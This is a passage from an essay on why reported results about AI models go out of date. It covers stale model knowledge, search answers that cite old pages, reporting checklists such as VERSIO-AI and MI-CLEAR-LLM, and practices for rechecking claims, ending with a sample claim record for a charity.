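A model can also give an outdated answer about something that changed well before its cutoff, because the old version had more time to spread across the web. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested this with medical evidence reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, which updates many of them as new studies appear. Its MedRevQA dataset has 16,501 questions, each with a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. MedChangeQA is a subset of 512 questions on which the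 verdict had changed.

The eight models tested gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the changed questions. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one 33% of the time, and only GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral 24B were clearly above that level. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 agreed more closely with the latest verdicts than with the outdated ones. The 32% to 41% range is therefore weak evidence that models rely more on old knowledge than on new, and stronger evidence that they were bad at these questions.

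Two other results support the explanation better. On the full dataset, the models' average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it, a drop that began long before their cutoffs. Vladika and colleagues also searched OLMo 2's public training data for the reviews' titles and found an almost steady decline in appearances from older reviews to recent ones. The questions in newer reviews might also be harder, which would lower the scores for a different reason.

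Models have a similar weakness with technology products. *When Facts Change* (2025) tested 12 models on changing facts, including updates to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The models got 53% to 76% right when choosing from a list, but only 12% to 51% when answering in their own words, as chatbots normally do.

Models often don't warn users that their information may be out of date. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes six conversations in which people asked for code that used the latest version of a software library. The model mentioned its knowledge cutoff before making suggestions in three of them and gave no warning in the other three.

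Telling the model today's date helps less than one might expect. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 351 target years. When asked for the current year, the models gave the intended one 94.6% of the time, but their choice between "was" and "will" after a phrase such as "In 2025 there" matched the intended year only 1.7% of the time. The models clearly had not applied the new date consistently, though it is unclear how much this affects ordinary answers.

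### Search that returns old pages

Web search fixes much of the problem. Walters and colleagues tested models on 225 facts that had changed after February 2026, and search raised their accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. The remaining errors are harder to spot because they come with a source. For example, Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as head of PayPal in March 2026. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked that August whether Chriss was the head of PayPal, it searched, got 18 results, opened none and said he was, citing PayPal's own website.

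In 54% of cases with its normal search, Luna opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the results. Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations identical search results. Answers based only on extracts were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. Luna is the lightest model in its family, so stronger ones may read more carefully.

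A model can open the right page and still answer wrongly. Hu and colleagues tested models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 answered 49% correctly without search and 70% with it. In most of the failures they analysed from the two best models, the model had found the information it needed but misread it or followed a conflicting page. Many of the questions came from a set designed to defeat leading models, so models should do better on everyday questions.

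Adding outdated pages to the correct ones lowered GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy by 6 points. The loss grew to 15 points when the mix included pages that answered a slightly different question, many of them newer than the correct page. An answer about the price of GPT-6.2 Astra could be wrong for the same reason if the newest result gives the price of its Ultrafast version.

### Using a model without relying on its memory

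Asking several chatbots isn't a substitute for checking a claim. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that AI systems consistently put that risk at about 10%, although people disagree widely about it. The models may agree because they learned from the same texts, so three matching answers can amount to one source. Models are also poor judges of their own abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found them overconfident about which tasks they could solve, even partway through a task. Testing a model on a task is therefore more reliable than asking whether it can do it.

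A model is more useful for finding and reading a primary page. In one of Walters and colleagues' experiments, the open-weight model gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes when it had to find the right page in a list of search results, but none when the question included that page. A reader can get much of this benefit by pasting the developer's current price list into the question, or by asking for the page's date and the sentence that supports the answer, then opening the link.

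When a model updates an old claim from new evidence, the details of its answer still need checking. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old medical recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions, but only 77.9% of its answers included everything that had changed. A smaller model kept outdated content in only 6% of its answers, but its common errors included omitting conditions and giving the wrong strength of recommendation. A similar error in summarising a price list would be to give the correct new price but omit the prompt length above which it rises.

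## Writing reports that stay correct

Human writers leave out conditions too, and a claim without its conditions is hard to recheck because nobody can tell which result would make it false. Most of the missing details take almost no effort to write down on the day of the test, but many are impossible to recover a year later.

### Rewriting one sentence

Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a paper on GPT-4o mini with the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis." To rewrite that headline, suppose, with invented figures, that the researchers gave the model 200 written cases in January 2026. It diagnosed 96 correctly, while a group of doctors averaged 140.

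| Detail added | Sentence |
|---|---|
| None | AI fails at clinical diagnosis. |
| Snapshot | gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 fails at clinical diagnosis. |
| Configuration | gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, with no tools, web search or worked examples and one attempt per case, fails at clinical diagnosis. |
| Date | In January 2026, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, with no tools, web search or worked examples and one attempt per case, failed at clinical diagnosis. |
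| Scope | In January 2026, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, with no tools, web search or worked examples and one attempt per case, named the correct diagnosis in 96 of 200 written cases. Doctors averaged 140. |

The last row leaves out the word "failed" because failing implies a pass mark, and the researchers never set one. A score of 48% looks poor beside the doctors' 70%, but it might be useful where there is no doctor. GPT-4o mini has no reasoning mode, but for a newer model the third row would also have to state whether reasoning was on and at what effort level.

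The final version is too long for a headline, which could instead read "Small 2024 AI model missed half the diagnoses in a written test." This keeps the kind of model, its year, the type of test and the past tense.

Researchers usually want to comment on today's AI as well. That comment belongs in a separate sentence, such as "Newer models will probably do better, but we haven't tried them on these cases." When it goes out of date, an editor can revise it without touching the sentence about January 2026, which will still be correct. Adding "still" or "currently" to the January 2026 sentence would make it go out of date too.

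### What the reporting standards ask for

Several groups have turned advice like this into checklists. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, which has 13 items and applies to tests of language models in any field.

| Part | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Model | 1. Exact version; 2. provider and access method; 3. dates of the tests |
| Choice and comparison | 4. Why they chose a cheaper or stronger model from the family; 5. whether their claim is about the frontier, models in ordinary use or one class of model; 6. what they compared it with |
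| Configuration | 7. Reasoning on or off; 8. reasoning effort; 9. tools and search; 10. surrounding software; 11. prompting |
| Evaluation and conclusion | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks item 1, 5 or 7. They estimate that reporting all three takes about 500 characters, or two sentences. The imaginary study could report them, along with the test date, in about 200 characters: "We tested gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, a small model without a reasoning mode, through OpenAI's API on 12–16 January 2026. The results describe this model, not the strongest ones available at the time."

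The standard is inconsistent about the date. Under the separate specification and its template for journals, journals would reject papers that omit the version (item 1) or the date (item 3), and Gringras and Salahshoor haven't yet reconciled the two rules. Journals would do best to require all four items, since the date takes only a few words and is sometimes the only clue to which snapshot a product was using. The standard is still a proposal and is open to comments.

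MI-CLEAR-LLM is a checklist for medical studies of language models' accuracy. The original version had six items: the model, how the researchers dealt with randomness, the exact prompts, how they entered the prompts, how they developed them, and whether the test questions were independent of the training data. In *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) expanded it to eight categories to cover models that researchers reach through an API or run themselves.

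Park and colleagues explain why such small details matter. In one radiology study, changing "Calculate" to "Determine" in a prompt substantially changed the answers. In a chatbot, earlier questions can influence later answers, whereas an API treats each request separately unless the researcher includes the earlier exchanges. If a paper reports only "we asked ChatGPT 50 questions", readers can't tell whether the researchers ran 50 independent tests or held one long conversation.

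Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, checked 159 papers from leading medical journals against the original six items.

| Detail | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% |
| Version | 97% |
| Date of the queries | 51% |
| Exact wording of prompts | 49% |
| Whether each question had its own chat session | 34% |
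| How the researchers dealt with randomness | 15% |
| Whether test data overlapped with data used for training or prompt development | 13% |
| Whether the model had access to the web | 6% |

The checklist breaks down into 14 details, and the two best papers reported 11 of them.

The 97% figure for versions probably includes papers that didn't give the exact version. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, found the exact version in only 28% of 246 radiology papers. The two studies covered different journals, but their definitions of a version probably explain more of the gap, since all 18 radiology papers in Ko and colleagues' sample counted as reporting one. "GPT-4", for example, distinguishes a model from GPT-3.5 but doesn't identify a snapshot.

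Suh and colleagues also looked for an improvement after July 2024, when another medical checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, came out. The share of papers giving an exact version rose only from 27% to 29%, and the share providing full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. This is only weak evidence that checklists don't work, because the later papers appeared within about five months of TRIPOD-LLM, and many researchers must have finished their experiments before they could read it.

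### Keeping a paper's claims up to date

Both checklists describe an experiment at one moment. Iacono adds steps for what happens afterwards, in six practices:

1. State what kind of claim the paper makes, for instance a current ranking or a lasting effect on people.
2. Publish "Model Facts", a record of the exact model, access route, dates, settings, tools and number of runs.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and which conclusions they might affect.
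4. For important claims that are likely to change, choose a small set of cases in advance and run them on a successor.
5. Keep the original analysis and publish any update as a dated addition.
6. Name the event or date that will prompt the next check, and write results in the past tense with their conditions.

The third practice takes an author perhaps an hour and doesn't require a new experiment. The fourth takes more effort and is less certain to work. Iacono suggests choosing a subset made up of borderline cases, difficult cases and cases where an error would be dangerous, but nobody has tested whether such a subset predicts the result of a full rerun. The subset also has to be large enough to detect the change that matters, like the housing charity's set of letters.

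Iacono examined 40 papers and other records that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 to see how often authors already do this. Seven gave a dated snapshot or something equally precise. Three clearly updated their evidence by rerunning some or all of the tests on a successor, and a fourth added a newer model without presenting it as an update. In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model already had a successor.

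Iacono chose the 40 records by hand to cover a wide range of tasks, with an AI model helping to find them, and changed the selection rules along the way. Nobody else checked the coding. All 40 tested an OpenAI model, perhaps partly because of how Iacono searched. The audit therefore can't show how common these practices are in research generally. Even if the sample had been random, seven out of 40 would be compatible with a true share from about 9% to 32%. The audit is better evidence that a paper can come out quickly and still be out of date. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old.

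Iacono also applied the practices to the audit itself, which took two days to produce with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in ChatGPT. The record is incomplete because ChatGPT didn't show which snapshot it used, and Iacono hadn't logged the session times, token use or cost. Authors can log those details from the start, but only providers can disclose the snapshot, so a researcher who needs a precise identifier should use an API or an open-weight model.

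The table compares the requirements of the three standards. The last column gives rough judgements of the work each one takes, except for the figure of two sentences, which is Gringras and Salahshoor's estimate.

| Standard | Main purpose | Seldom reported | Cost to authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERSIO-AI | Show which AI system the claim is about | Reasoning mode, tools, test date | Two sentences for the core items; a longer methods section for all 13 |
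| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Let others assess and repeat a medical test | Web access, overlap with training data, randomness | Careful logs and a supplement; repeated runs multiply the cost of testing |
| Iacono's practices | Keep the claim correct after publication | Exact snapshot, tests of a successor | A short note at acceptance; new tests only for sensitive claims |

An author who can do only one thing should save the testing script and its raw output, including the model name the server returns, because most other details can be reconstructed from those files.

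### Findings that outlast a model

A well-reported result stays correct as it ages, but it may no longer interest anyone. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, asks why readers should care whether one obsolete model beat another. He finds the best score across a group of models more useful, because it shows how close the task was to being solved. He argues that a failure shared by every model is the most valuable finding, since it may point to a limitation of the technology.

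Reiter's example is the Oxford study of medical advice. GPT-4o did better than Cohere's Command R+, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would beat the newer Command A. He is more interested in the fact that all three models did worse when members of the public used them. He takes this as evidence that a chatbot needs to communicate well with patients as well as know medicine. He doesn't assume that newer models have the same problem, but anyone who claims they have solved it needs an experiment to show it.

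Reiter is right about what deserves the most space in a paper, but a failure shared by several models can also mislead. Models from the same year are trained in similar ways on much of the same text, so three of them may share a weakness that the next generation lacks. They may also all be marked wrong on a question because the answer key is wrong. Testing models from different years as well as different developers helps with the first problem, and reading the failures by hand helps with the second. Facchini's finding about founders from elite universities is more convincing than most because it appeared in models from five developers over thirteen months.

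A study that includes several generations of models can also report a trend. "OpenAI's leading models scored 30%, 48% and 65% in 2024, 2025 and 2026" shows the direction and rough pace of change. This gives readers a better idea of what to expect next year than "The best model scored 48%", and it remains useful when the next model appears. The test and configuration have to stay the same, or the trend may reflect changes in the method, as it partly did when METR revised its tasks.

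Researchers also need access to the old models. If the series includes an open-weight model, others can measure at least that one again later.

Trials with patients are harder to repeat for each generation of models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues briefly suggest designing them so that the model can be replaced, but they haven't tested this. The protocol for such a trial could describe the service, for example a chatbot that helps patients decide whether to see a doctor, and set a safety test that any new model must pass before it replaces the old one. Throughout the trial, patients would be randomly assigned to the chatbot or to ordinary care, and the researchers would record which model snapshot each patient used.

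If a trial switches to newer models as it runs, its main result describes a service that uses recent models, which is closer to what a hospital would be buying. However, the trial gives a less certain estimate for each model. If it recruits 1,200 patients over 18 months and uses three models for six months each, only 400 patients, including those in ordinary care, contribute to the estimate for any one model. The margin of error for that estimate is √3, or about 1.7, times as wide as for the whole trial. Comparing each model only with patients who received ordinary care in the same months prevents a seasonal change, such as winter flu, from being mistaken for an effect of the new model.

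### Whether journals are too slow

The physician Vinay Prasad thinks academic medicine is too slow to study AI products at all. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, he criticizes a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper that compared the accuracy of several products. Its last tests took place in February, so its results were at least four months old when it came out, and Prasad calls it "already obsolete". He also argues that accuracy will have little effect on which medical AI doctors use, because they care more about speed and access to patient records.

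Prasad has a point about the ranking. A new release can change which product comes first, so a reader choosing a product in June needed newer tests. But four months is fast for a journal, less than the median time between submission and publication in Gabashvili's data. If even that is too slow for a ranking, researchers should publish rankings elsewhere. Iacono suggests posting dated results and updates as preprints while journals concentrate on conclusions that should last.

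Prasad's objection is much weaker for findings about human behaviour. Without random assignment, METR would not have discovered that its programmers were wrong about their own speed. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing their human participants with simulated ones, and Reiter's main lesson from their study is that such shortcuts can't show how well a chatbot works for people. A quick accuracy test would have missed both results. They took longer to obtain, but human behaviour changes more slowly than leaderboard rankings.

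If Prasad is right that doctors will choose products for speed and convenience, buyers will put little pressure on developers to improve accuracy, so independent tests of accuracy become more important. Without those tests, a hospital would have to rely largely on the developers' own figures. The better response to slow trials is to run them on newer models and shorten the delays before submission.

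### How institutions keep reviews current

Medicine has dealt with ageing evidence for decades, mostly through systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 reviews of treatments until new evidence gave a strong reason to update them. A strong reason was a change in statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, or an important new finding such as a previously unknown harm.

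The median review lasted 5.5 years before it needed updating, but 23% needed it within two years of publication and 7% on the day they came out. One reason is that reviews are published months after their last search for studies. In *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?*, the median delay was eight months.

The 5.5 years is not directly comparable with the finding that nearly all AI papers now appear after a successor to the model they tested. Shojania and colleagues counted changes in the evidence for a conclusion, while the audits of AI papers count new models. A new model is like a new drug in the same class, which may or may not change what doctors should do. A comparable study of AI would follow a sample of published claims and record when a later test contradicted each one.

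In a living review, the authors keep searching for new studies and adding them. This seems well suited to AI, but it commits a team to work without an end date. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* warns that an update can take as much effort as the original review. When researchers updated a review of nerve pain in animals after three years, they found 11,000 new publications to screen. At half a minute each, screening would take one person about 92 hours, before anyone read a full paper.

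Updating a report often leaves its conclusions unchanged. According to *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, only 3% to 9% of updates to reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration lead to different results and conclusions. Cochrane recommended an update every two years, but *The global stock of research evidence relevant to health systems policymaking* found that only 30% of 501 Cochrane reviews met that target. Updating everything on a fixed schedule takes a lot of work, and institutions often don't keep to it.

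A less demanding approach is to look for signs of change before redoing the review. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes a programme that did this for 24 reviews in 2011 and 2012, giving each a high, medium or low priority for updating. The triggers for rechecking AI claims work the same way. A living review of AI probably makes sense only when many people depend on the answer and new evidence often changes it. Its funders should decide in advance when it will stop, so that readers don't mistake an abandoned page for a current one.

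The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts write for governments, combines a full annual edition with shorter updates. The first edition came out in January 2025. The report's leaders later wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models had been a recent development then and were now in everyday use by millions. The *First key update* (15 October 2025) covered capabilities and their risks, and the *Second key update* (25 November 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. The next full edition came out on 3 February 2026.

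Updating one subject at a time is sensible because the experts don't have to reopen everything else. The timing was less helpful, since readers waited about nine months for the first update and then received two updates and a new edition within four months. Updates tied to events, such as the arrival of reasoning models, might have reached policymakers when the old text first became misleading. People will also keep finding and quoting the original, so it should link to each update.

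### A claim record

A small organisation can do the same with one table per claim. The example continues the housing charity's test of AI on letters from tenants, with invented results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On 1 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 wrote an acceptable reply to 36 of 60 test letters. We require 48, so staff will keep writing the replies. |
| Evidence | Folder "Letters test, December 2026", with all letters, replies and grades, the prompt, and the model name the server returned. High reasoning effort, no web search, one attempt per letter. Two caseworkers graded the replies using the standard agreed on 20 November. |
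| Date | Tested 1 December 2026; recorded 5 December 2026 |
| Expected life | About ten months if the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year. Recheck by 1 May 2027. |
| Trigger | A new leader on ECI, a successor to Claude Fable 5.2, or a change in housing law that affects the answer key |
| Owner | Head of casework; the IT manager if that post is vacant |

The owner is listed by job title because the person may leave before May. If a new model takes the lead in March and passes 47 letters, the owner should add that result below the old one and run the set several more times before deciding anything. A difference of one letter is well within the normal variation between runs, and the model may already be good enough.
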